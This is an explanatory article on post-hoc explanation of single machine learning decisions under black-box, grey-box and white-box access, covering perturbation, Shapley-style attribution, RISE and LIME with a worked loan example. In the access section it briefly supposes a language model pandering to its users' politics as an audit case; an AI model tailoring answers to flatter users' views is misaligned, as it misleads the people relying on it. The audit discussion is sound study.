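# Explaining individual machine learning decisions without full model transparency

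## One decision, and the access an explainer has

Machine learning models help decide loan applications, medical diagnoses and jail sentences. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training to fit past examples, and even the people who built it often cannot tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. Explaining an individual decision means finding out, after the model has answered, what in the input led to that answer. The person asking may be a bank officer, a doctor, an auditor or a rejected applicant, and most of them see only part of the model.

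The *target model* is the model whose decision needs explaining. The *owner* is the company or public body that controls the model and decides what others may see of it. The *explainer* is the person or program that produces the explanation. *Features* are the parts of the input that an explanation refers to as units, such as an applicant's income, a patch of an image, or a sentence in a document.

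### One case rather than the whole model

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives "Why did my loan get rejected?" as its example of a local explanation, which concerns a single case. Its example of a global explanation is a standard model of epidemics, which describes the whole course of an outbreak in a few equations. Large machine learning models can rarely be summarized so briefly, and even a true summary can mislead about one case. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues trained a classifier to tell one species of iris from two others by four measurements of the flower. Petal size mattered most, but one of the other species had smaller petals than the first and the other had larger ones, so the directions of the effect cancel when averaged over both.

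The quality of an explanation is separate from the quality of the decision it explains. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of someone else's missed payment, which a clerical error added to the applicant's record. "The missed payment tipped the decision" is a true explanation of a bad decision, and the applicant needs it to contest the refusal. "Your income is too low" may sound more convincing but not be why the model refused them. *Correctness* is a property of the decision. *Fidelity*, which much of the literature calls faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the target model does. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation.

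Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between the accuracy of a decision and the accuracy of its explanation in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. When the explanation is itself a small model that makes predictions, the distinction can be expressed in numbers. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines accuracy by comparing predictions with the true outcomes, and fidelity by comparing the small model's predictions with the target model's. A small model with high fidelity should therefore repeat the target model's mistakes.

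Plausibility is the more dangerous property to confuse with fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that justifies its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because they would learn to distrust answers justified by punctuation, yet the highlights would not show which words the model relied on. For a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with its explanation, Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot check fidelity by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

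They do not ask for perfect faithfulness, though, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must depart from it somewhere. Instead, they propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers measure this indirectly, using proxy tests that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

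### What an explainer may see

The least an owner can disclose about a decision is the *hard label*, such as approve or refuse. With hard labels, an explainer can see whether a change to the input flips the decision, but not whether a change that failed to flip it brought it closer to flipping. A *score*, the number behind the decision, shows that too. Many models compute a probability for each possible answer, and a language model computes one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An explainer can take the logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities, called the *log-odds*, and use it to measure how far a change in the input pushed the model from one answer towards the other.

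Deeper access includes the model's intermediate results. An *embedding* is a list of numbers into which the model converts an input, and *activations* are the values its layers compute on the way to the output. *Gradients* measure how fast the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusted, and anyone who has them and the code to run the model can compute everything mentioned so far. Documentation and training data are a separate category because they concern how the model was made.

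*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts these possibilities into levels, partly using terms from security and software testing.

| Access | What the explainer gets | Questions it can answer about one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Free choice of inputs, and the resulting outputs | Which changes to the input change the output? |
| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as embeddings, activations or sampling probabilities | How strongly did the model favour this answer? Is a given piece of information present in its inner layers? |
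| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, run remotely, without the ability to copy its parameters | The same questions as under white-box access, if the remote tools are flexible enough |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, and the ability to train the model further | How sensitive is the output to every feature at once? Which internal steps produced it? |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, code, training data, deployment details, results of internal tests | Where might the pattern behind the decision have come from, and did the owner know of it? |

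Black-box access may or may not include a score or probability. If a credit model normally returns a score, that score is an output, so black-box access includes it.

De facto white-box access lets an explainer analyse a model without receiving its parameters, which the owner fears could be stolen. The explainer sends an analysis to the owner's servers, which run it on the model and return only the results. Casper and colleagues regard this as a very light shade of grey-box access. They mention OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as a limited example, since it lets outsiders run a process on hidden parameters. In another design, the explainer develops the analysis on a mock model and then submits it to run on the real one. However, the results can also leak information about the model. If the servers return certain combinations of weights and activations often enough, the recipient might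 be able to reconstruct the parameters. Even probabilities can reveal some information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite work that used them to infer details of a model's size and architecture.

Papers define grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues include some further training on the evaluator's own data, whereas Casper and colleagues list it under white-box access. The glossary of *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying safety claims, counts gradients as grey-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for the logs, prompts and stored documents of a firm that deploys another company's model and cannot look inside it. They add that real access is often fragmentary, with weights but no training data,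 or logs but no system prompt. A report of "grey-box access" therefore tells the reader little unless it lists what the auditor had access to.

Casper and colleagues argue that the level of access matters a great deal. With queries alone, an explainer can attribute a decision to features only by altering the input and watching the output, and they cite evidence that such explanations often mislead about cause. They illustrate what internal access adds with a language model that might pander to its user's politics. Queries can turn up examples of pandering, but finding nothing in the model's internal representations that distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones is much stronger evidence of equal treatment than failing to find examples through queries.

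Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the indispensable minimum. They compare it to crash-testing a car, and compare access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. They argue against relying on documents because the same training data or training procedure can yield many models that behave differently. They recount that, around 2017, one objective in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. An auditor who had read the objective might have questioned it early, but could not have learned from any such document why a particular post appeared in one person's feed. Their view seems right for a single decision, because outside information suggests what to look for, but confirming it requires access to the trained model.

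More access does not by itself produce better answers. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks on simulated patients, planted a known relationship in some of them, and asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to find it. With the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra recovered a planted interaction in only one of three runs on networks of 3,457 weights. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of those runs it could only query the network's predictions, and in the other 27 it also had the weights. These were smooth networks with at most 20 inputs, which an auditor could query freely, and the task was to describe the whole network. The result is a reason not to treat weights as valuable in themselves, but it does not carry over to a language model with billions of weights.

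Not everyone who wants to explain a decision can query the model freely. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* noted in 2018 that the literature had hardly addressed whether the explainer can query at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, and whether the explainer knows all the features the model uses. A rejected applicant typically has one decision and cannot query the model, which is less than black-box access. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that black-box access is typical of most current third-party evaluations. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes AI companies as becoming more restrictive about their data and architectures as they compete.

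### From single features to closed models

Explanations of single predictions predate the current concern with closed systems, and at first they depended on the type of model. In a decision tree, the path from root to leaf is an explanation because it lists the conditions that the case met. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, treats features as independent within each class, so the logarithm of its equation splits into one term per feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show such a split for a passenger on the Titanic. The model's estimate of her chance of survival was 67 per cent, against 32 per cent for passengers in general. Being female raised the estimate, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. An *attribution* is a set of numbers like this, one for each feature's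 contribution to a single output.

If an explanation method works with only one type of model, switching to another type means replacing the method too. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a general method that needed only the model's predictions, and Lemaire and colleagues published a similar one that year. Both methods give the model *perturbations*, which are copies of the input with one feature's value changed. The feature's contribution is the original prediction minus the average prediction over those copies.

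Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how this can go wrong with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if either part is true. Hiding either 1 alone leaves the answer at 1, so neither value seems to matter when judged one at a time, although together they determine the result. Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, had responded by examining every subset of the features. This corrects the error, but the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and twenty features have more than a million. The 2010 paper used random sampling instead and tied the result to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. With this method, the two values in "1 OR 1" receive equal credit.

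Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain individual decisions. When a classifier returned only labels, they trained a second classifier to imitate it and used the second classifier's gradients. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a simple model to the target model's outputs near one input.

Much of this work addressed models that were hard to understand, whether or not access to them was restricted. Closed language models are both hard to understand and restricted. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) observes that the most powerful generative models run on their providers' machines, where outsiders can only send queries and sometimes receive probabilities with the answers. This rules out many of the newer techniques. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) notes that methods based on gradients or internal components require full access, while model-agnostic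 methods need only inputs and outputs. One response is to study an open model in place of the closed one, but access still limits which comparisons between models are possible. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), comparing two models' attributions requires only the log-probabilities of their most likely tokens, while comparing their internal mechanisms requires open weights.

### A loan refused

A lending rule small enough to check by hand shows what the methods have to deal with. The target model computes

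score = 10 × income − 8 × loans − 6 × loans × missed payments

where income is in units of €10,000 and "loans" is the number of loans the applicant already has. The bank approves at a score of 20 or more.

| | Income | Loans | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 3 | 2 | 1 | 30 − 16 − 12 = 2 | Refuse |
| Reference applicant | 5 | 1 | 0 | 50 − 8 − 0 = 42 | Approve |

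The second row is a *reference input*, often called a baseline. Its values replace the applicant's when a method removes a feature. Relative to this reference, an attribution must account for a gap of 2 − 42 = −40 points. A different reference would give a different gap. An explainer who receives only hard labels sees "refuse" and "approve", not the gap.

Half of the 40-point drop is easy to attribute, because lowering the reference applicant's income from 5 to 3 takes off 20 points whatever the other two features are. The other 20 points come from loans and missed payments, which interact because the missed payment takes off 6 points for each loan the applicant has. Adding the second loan alone takes off 8 points, and adding the missed payment alone takes off 6, but making both changes takes off 20, which is 6 more than the sum of the separate effects. Neither feature alone accounts for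 those 6 extra points, so even an explainer who has the complete formula must decide whether to assign them to loans, to missed payments, partly to each, or to the pair as a unit.

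## Removing or replacing parts of the input

Most black-box methods submit altered versions of an input to the target model and compare the outputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this step in 26 published explanation methods. They trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one respect.

According to Covert and colleagues, three choices define each of these methods: how to remove features, which model output to examine, and how to summarise the results. Any way of removing features can be combined with any output and any summary.

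### Leave-one-out on the refused loan

The simplest combination is to replace one feature at a time with its reference value and subtract the new score from the original. This is called *leave-one-out*, or *occlusion* when the features are patches of an image. The refused applicant's original score was 2.

| Feature restored to its reference value | New score | Decision | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
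| Income, from 3 to 5 | 22 | Approve | 2 − 22 = −20 |
| Loans, from 2 to 1 | 16 | Refuse | 2 − 16 = −14 |
| Missed payments, from 1 to 0 | 14 | Refuse | 2 − 14 = −12 |

The attributions sum to −46, but the gap between the applicant and the reference applicant is only −40. The difference arises because loans and missed payments interact. Restoring either feature removes the 6-point penalty for having both, so leave-one-out counts that penalty twice. Each number still correctly measures how much restoring that one feature would help, but the numbers can't be treated as shares of a total.

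The explainer can also start from the reference applicant and substitute each of the refused applicant's values separately. The resulting effects (−20, −8 and −6) sum to −34, because the interaction never appears. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) computes each feature's effect both ways and subtracts the standalone effect from the effect in context to get the feature's interaction with everything else. For loans, the standalone effect is −8 and the effect in context is −14, so the interaction is −6.

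The comparison also helps with cases like "1 OR 1", where each value has a standalone effect of 1 and an effect in context of 0. Oh's scheme labels such features redundant. On eight real datasets, 45 to 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly identical Shapley-based attributions received different labels, so a single number per feature often doesn't show how the feature acts.

### Which output to watch

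With hard labels, leave-one-out on the loan would show only that restoring income flips the decision. Loans and missed payments would seem not to matter, because the application is still refused when only one of them is restored. But restoring both raises the score to 22, which is enough for approval.

A probability carries more information than a predicted label, but the ranking of features may depend on whether changes are measured in probability or log-odds. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 and a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 are equal as differences in probability. In log-odds, using natural logarithms, the first is about 0.04 and the second about 0.70.

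Some of the methods that Covert and colleagues list measure how removing a feature changes the model's error instead of its prediction. They test whether the feature made the answer more correct, which requires knowing the true answer. A bank, for example, rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The prediction is the natural output to measure when the goal is to explain a decision rather than judge it.

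### What takes the place of a removed feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so an explainer can rarely leave one out. Text is a partial exception, since a model can still process a document with a sentence deleted. With tabular data, deleting a feature means training another model without it. Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja did this in 2009, training a separate model for each subset of features. But the applicant wants to know about the model that refused the loan, and retraining produces a different model. An outsider without the training data also could not do the retraining.

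A fixed reference value takes less computation because it requires only one other input, but the attribution then depends on that input. If the explainer uses zeros instead of the reference applicant, setting income to zero lowers the score from 2 to −28, so income gets an attribution of +30 instead of −20. Both figures are right, because the applicant earns less than the reference applicant but more than nothing. A rejected applicant probably wants the comparison with someone the bank would approve. An attribution means little unless the reader knows which reference was used.

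*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that masking an image after preprocessing fixes a constant reference image, a choice the explainer may not notice. Zero then stands for whatever colour the preprocessing converts to zero, which need not be black. The choice of reference can also affect comparisons between methods. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), changing the reference changed which attribution methods performed best in a fidelity test.

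For images, a common alternative to filling a region with plain colour is to blur it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, point out that an oval piece of a photograph on a blank canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier. Blurring avoids sharp edges but leaves information behind. Good classifiers can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, and Covert and colleagues conclude that blurring does not fully remove a feature, since large, smooth objects such as mountains survive it.

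### Marginal and conditional replacement

Instead of relying on one reference, an explainer can draw replacement values from many other records and average the outputs. *Marginal* replacement draws them without regard to the features that stay. *Conditional* replacement draws only values that fit the features that stay. If x_S stands for the features kept and X for a randomly drawn record, the two averages are

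marginal: E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

When features are independent of one another, the two are equal. When features depend on each other, each has a characteristic failure.

Marginal replacement can produce impossible inputs. Suppose the bank counts missed payments only on loans that the applicant still has. To remove the number of loans, the explainer may replace it with a zero drawn from a debt-free person's record. The target model then receives an applicant who has no loans but has missed a payment on a current loan. The lending formula's output of 30 is harmless, but a trained model's output could be almost anything because its training data contained no such case.

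Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show how badly marginal replacement can distort explanations. They generated records with 20 features that normally all reflect one hidden yes-or-no value. In one per cent of the records, the first five features contradicted the rest. A detector classified every record correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest attributions. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the data had little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement had combined features from records with opposite hidden values, which created new outliers.

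Conditional replacement can credit a feature that the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns the first and ignores the second. In the data the two inputs always agree, and each is 1 half the time, so the average output is 1/2. If both inputs are 1 and the explainer keeps only the second, drawing the first conditionally, the first must also be 1. The output rises from 1/2 to 1, so the ignored input appears to contribute 1/2. Marginal replacement draws 0 and 1 equally often for the first input, so the average stays at 1/2 and the ignored input gets no credit. Leave-one-out with conditional replacement has a different problem on this model. It gives both inputs zero, even the one that determines the output, because each can be inferred from the other.

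Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement is correct in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world, and that setting one input leaves the others unchanged. Covert and colleagues favour conditional replacement, which they describe as the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

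In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. They trained a model on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set the top features to their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response to a drug, the conditional ranking found more of the 40.

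The loan result was almost certain in advance. For a linear model like theirs, a marginal attribution equals the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change the test measures. Janzing and colleagues also use that product as the correct answer in their experiments, whereas Frye and colleagues define the correct answer by how the data were generated. The experiments show what each kind of replacement does well, but they cannot settle which question an explanation should answer.

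The difference between marginal and conditional attributions matters most when discrimination is at issue. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further to suppress its dependence on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5 per cent of cases. Marginal attributions gave sex zero importance in the new network, while conditional attributions were similar for both networks. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model that predicts death within five years. Conditional attributions gave importance to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with features that were. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination may want attributions that do this, but they would mislead an applicant who asks which inputs affected the model's decision.

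*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, in which changing one feature also changes the features it causes in the real world. This requires knowing those causal relationships.

Conditional replacement is also harder to do. In a table with many features, few or no other records will match the kept values exactly, so *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses the records nearest to the case on those features. A generative model can supply fitting values instead, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that someone must then validate that model too. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that conditional attributions inherit the errors of the estimated distribution. A rejected applicant usually has no other records, which rules out both marginal and conditional replacement.

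User feedback will not identify the right replacement rule either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rules while keeping the summary method and the display the same. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, no rule reliably made decisions more accurate, but conditional replacement raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent compared with showing no explanation.

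To explain a single refusal, marginal replacement or a well-chosen reference applicant seems the better default, because neither can attribute the refusal to a feature that the model ignores. The explainer still has to check whether the altered inputs make sense. Oh similarly uses marginal replacement by default and conditional replacement as a check.

### How often generated inputs are impossible

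Some explainers generate altered inputs by adding random noise to the original values. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) measured how often this produces people who could not exist. The experiment used five numerical features from UCI Adult, a census dataset also used by Frye and colleagues: age, education level, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. Burger chose 250 cases and generated 5,000 altered copies of each by three procedures. The first added independent noise to each feature, scaled to how much that feature varies in the data. The second added noise that preserved the correlations between features. The third drew complete records from the 150 most similar people in the training data.

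An altered copy broke a physical constraint if its age, capital gain or capital loss was negative, or if its working week was outside 0 to 168 hours. Of the copies made with independent noise, 72.86 per cent broke at least one constraint, compared with 73.20 per cent for correlation-preserving noise and none for local resampling.

Most violations were negative capital gains or losses. When a person has neither gains nor losses, both values start at zero, so symmetric noise makes each one negative half the time, and at least one is negative in three quarters of the copies. Preserving correlations does not help, because the noise can still push values below zero.

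The 73 per cent therefore depends on the features used and is not a general error rate for noise-based methods. With a different set of features that excluded capital gains and losses, a noise-based sampler broke the constraints in only 0.211 per cent of copies. The zero for resampling is unsurprising, because a real person's record cannot contain a negative age. Resampling whole records also changes several features at once, so the explainer cannot attribute a change in output to any one of them.

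All of Burger's constraints apply to single features. Marginal replacement would satisfy them, since every value comes from a real record, but it could still produce an applicant with no debt and a missed payment. Burger also separates impossible inputs from unusual ones, and does not treat either as proof that an explanation is wrong. Burger's results illustrate a warning from Casper and colleagues that the way evaluators design their queries biases what they find.

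### Random masks for images

Leave-one-out takes little compute because it needs only one altered input per feature, but the "1 OR 1" problem can also arise with images. If either of two sheep is enough for the model to answer "sheep", hiding one changes its output little. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, therefore hides random combinations of regions. It needs only the target model's probability for the class in question.

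1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels with smooth transitions, then cut out a piece of 224 × 224 pixels, the size of the image, at a random offset. The result is a mask with values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens the regions that are off, and submit it to the target model.
4. Record the probability, and repeat with new masks.
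5. Score each pixel by averaging the masks' values at that pixel, weighted by the recorded probabilities.

For N masks, the score of a pixel is

importance = Σ (probability for masked image × mask value at the pixel) ÷ (N × average mask value)

A pixel scores highly if the model's confidence tends to stay high when that pixel is visible. The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable and avoids scattered changes to single pixels, which can cause large, unwarranted changes in a classifier's output.

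Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one standard classifier, VGG16, and 8,000 for another, ResNet50. By comparison, a square 64 pixels wide, moved across the same image in steps of 8 pixels, has only 441 positions. They acknowledge that RISE requires a lot of computation and that its maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects differ in size. On a metered or rate-limited service, thousands of queries for one decision may be too expensive or take too long.

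In one example, ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Researchers still use the method as a benchmark. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for example, runs it with 4,000 masks to check whether explanations that use a model's internals are more faithful than one that does not.

A feature's RISE score is the model's average output when that feature is kept, not the feature's contribution. In the loan example, three features allow only eight combinations of the applicant's values and the reference values, so no sampling is necessary. The average output is 13.5 over the combinations that keep the applicant's income, 18 over those that keep the loans, and 19 over those that keep the missed payment. A feature that the model ignores would get 23.5, the average over all eight. The order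 is informative, since keeping the applicant's income gives the lowest average, but the numbers do not add up to the 40-point gap. Covert and colleagues explain that this is because RISE never subtracts the outputs with the feature absent.

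## Fitting a simple model near the decision

RISE averages the target model's outputs over many altered copies of an input. An explainer can also use those copies and outputs to fit a *local surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the target model near one input, and read the explanation from its coefficients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave almost like a straight line near one input.

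### The algorithm

1. Choose features that a person can understand, such as single words or patches of similar pixels. The target model itself may work with something else, such as embeddings.
2. Make altered copies of the input. Each copy keeps a random selection of the features and loses the rest.
3. Submit every copy to the target model and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
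5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, allowing only a few features to have a coefficient other than zero.
6. Read the coefficients as the attribution.

Let f be the target model, g the linear model, z an altered copy, and z′ a list of ones and zeros that records which features the copy keeps. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over all the copies. The squared difference is the *loss*, which grows as the two models disagree. The weight π(z) is the *proximity kernel*:

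π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the *kernel width*. With a small width, only very close copies count. The last term, Ω(g), is a *complexity penalty*. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a linear model with at most K features and to infinity for any other, which strictly limits the number of features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they select features with the Lasso, a form of regression that reduces weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the remaining coefficients by least squares.

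LIME needs only black-box access to the model. Predicted probabilities are preferable, but the method also works with hard labels. In 2016, explaining one random forest prediction using 5,000 altered copies of the input took less than 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from Google's image classifier Inception took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. The test did not check whether the words' coefficients had the right size. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards,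 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The choice of features limits what an explanation can express. Image patches cannot explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro", because the tint is in all the patches. Readers can also infer more from an explanation than the method supports. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (2016), an introduction for a wider audience by the same authors, examines why Inception gave some probability to "pool table" for a photograph of a tree frog. It suggests that the frog's eyes and hands look like billiard balls on a green background. LIME can show that those patches raised the probability, but the resemblance to billiard balls is the paper's interpretation.

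### The refused loan in different neighbourhoods

The loan has three features, so the explainer can submit all eight combinations of the applicant's and the reference applicant's values instead of a random sample. The two right-hand columns show two ways to weight the combinations.

| Applicant's values kept | Score | Equal weights | Weight divided by 3 for each replaced value |
|---|---|---|---|
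| All three | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Loans and missed payments | 22 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Income and missed payments | 16 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Income and loans | 14 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Missed payments | 36 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Loans | 34 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Income | 22 | 1 | 1/9 |
| None | 42 | 1 | 1/27 |

With no complexity penalty, the best-fitting linear models have these coefficients:

| Weighting | Income | Loans | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
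| Equal weights | −20 | −11 | −9 |
| Divided by 3 for each replaced value | −20 | −12.5 | −10.5 |
| Limit as the weights concentrate on the applicant | −20 | −14 | −12 |

Each coefficient estimates the effect of having the applicant's value instead of the reference value. Income gets −20 under every weighting because it does not interact with the other features. The coefficients for loans and missed payments vary because 6 points are taken off only when the two occur together. The linear model has no term for this combination, so it adds 3 of those points to each feature's effect with equal weights, 4.5 with the second weighting, and all 6 in the limit. The limit gives the same answer as leave-one-out.

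Each of the three answers is correct because it is the best linear description of the same formula in a different neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is therefore part of the explanation. An applicant who receives "loans: −12.5" without the weighting cannot tell what the number means.

Limiting the number of features also changes the explanation. With a limit of two, the equal-weight fit keeps income at −20 and loans at −11 but drops the missed payment. If the missed payment was a clerical error, the explanation omits the one fact the applicant could contest.

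With hard labels, a wide neighbourhood can detect effects that a narrow one misses. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, a fit with equal weights gives coefficients of −0.75 for income and −0.25 each for loans and missed payments. Leave-one-out had shown no effect for loans or missed payments, but this fit detects them because some copies restore both. As the weights concentrate on the applicant, the coefficients for these two features shrink back to zero.

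In practice, the kernel width is usually set by convention. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) describes LIME's kernel as a heuristic choice, unlike that of KernelSHAP, a related method whose weights make the coefficients equal Shapley values. Changing the width can reverse an explanation. In an example from *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it at widths above 0.2, which include the default of 25.

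Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that this problem extends beyond LIME. They prove that eight common methods, including occlusion and several based on gradients, all fit a linear model to the target model and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that however well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error, across all inputs, of the best single linear model. So unless the target model is itself linear, no explanation can be best everywhere, and Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best one without specifying a neighbourhood is futile.

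### Measuring local fidelity

To measure a surrogate's fidelity, an explainer submits new copies to both models and compares the outputs. One measure is the average squared difference, or *squared disagreement*. Another is R², which compares the surrogate with a constant:

R² = 1 − (squared differences between surrogate and target) ÷ (squared differences between the target's outputs and their average)

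An R² of 1 means perfect agreement. Zero means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means it does worse. In the loan example, the equal-weight surrogate misses each of the eight scores by 1.5 points and has an R² of 0.985. With only income and loans, R² falls to 0.85.

Burger showed in an experiment with points on a plane that both measures depend on which copies the explainer uses for the comparison. A neural network learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and Burger chose 50 places where it assigned the two classes almost equal probabilities. Around each place, Burger drew 3,000 copies by adding random noise and fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability and separates the classes with a straight line. Burger used another 4,500 copies to compare the regression with the network. *Skill* in the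 table below is one minus the surrogate's squared disagreement with the network divided by that of a constant forecast.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of copies | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogate was least faithful near the point it was meant to explain. A squared disagreement of 0.1094 corresponds to a typical error of about 33 percentage points. The overall figure barely reflects this because fewer than one in twenty copies fell that close. Fitting to hard labels instead of probabilities made almost no difference, although Burger still needed the probabilities to measure the disagreement.

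These cases were hard for a linear surrogate because all 50 points lay on a curved boundary and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is large for crescents that together span only about three units. We can't tell from these figures how large the error would be for a typical loan decision, but they show that an explainer should measure fidelity near the case itself as well as over the whole neighbourhood.

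A surrogate that fits well may not give the only reasonable explanation. In another experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the UCI Adult census data. Each explanation used 1,500 copies based on the 150 most similar people in the training data. Burger changed how the copies were drawn, kept LIME's fitting procedure the same, and measured squared disagreement on the 50 most similar people in a separate set. Drawing a second set of copies in the same way changed the top-ranked feature for 8 per cent of people. Shuffling each feature's values among the copies, which breaks the relationships between features, changed it for 20.4 per cent, yet squared disagreement rose only from 0.00642 to 0.00656.

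Two surrogates can therefore fit about equally well but give the same person different main reasons for a decision. Burger does not treat either set of coefficients as automatically wrong, since each may describe a different aspect of a model whose features interact.

LIME's own way of generating copies did much worse. Squared disagreement rose to 0.01718, and the top feature differed from the original for 90 per cent of people. LIME's copies covered a wider range and included more unusual people, so the experiment cannot show which difference was responsible.

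### Different answers from repeated runs

*ABLE* (2025) defines a stable explanation as one that changes little when the explainer adds slight noise to the input or draws a new random sample. LIME often fails the second condition. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 photographs and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches from each run. At the default width for images, only about 40% of the patches that appeared in either of two lists appeared in both, or about 11 of the 20 in each list, even with more than 2,000 copies per run.

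They trace the problem to tiny weights. At the default width of 0.25, each missing patch divides a copy's weight by almost 9 million. A random copy of an image with 20 patches is missing about ten of them, so its weight is practically zero. The version of LIME they studied also penalises large coefficients. With so little weight on the data, this penalty dominates and shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and chance largely determines their order.

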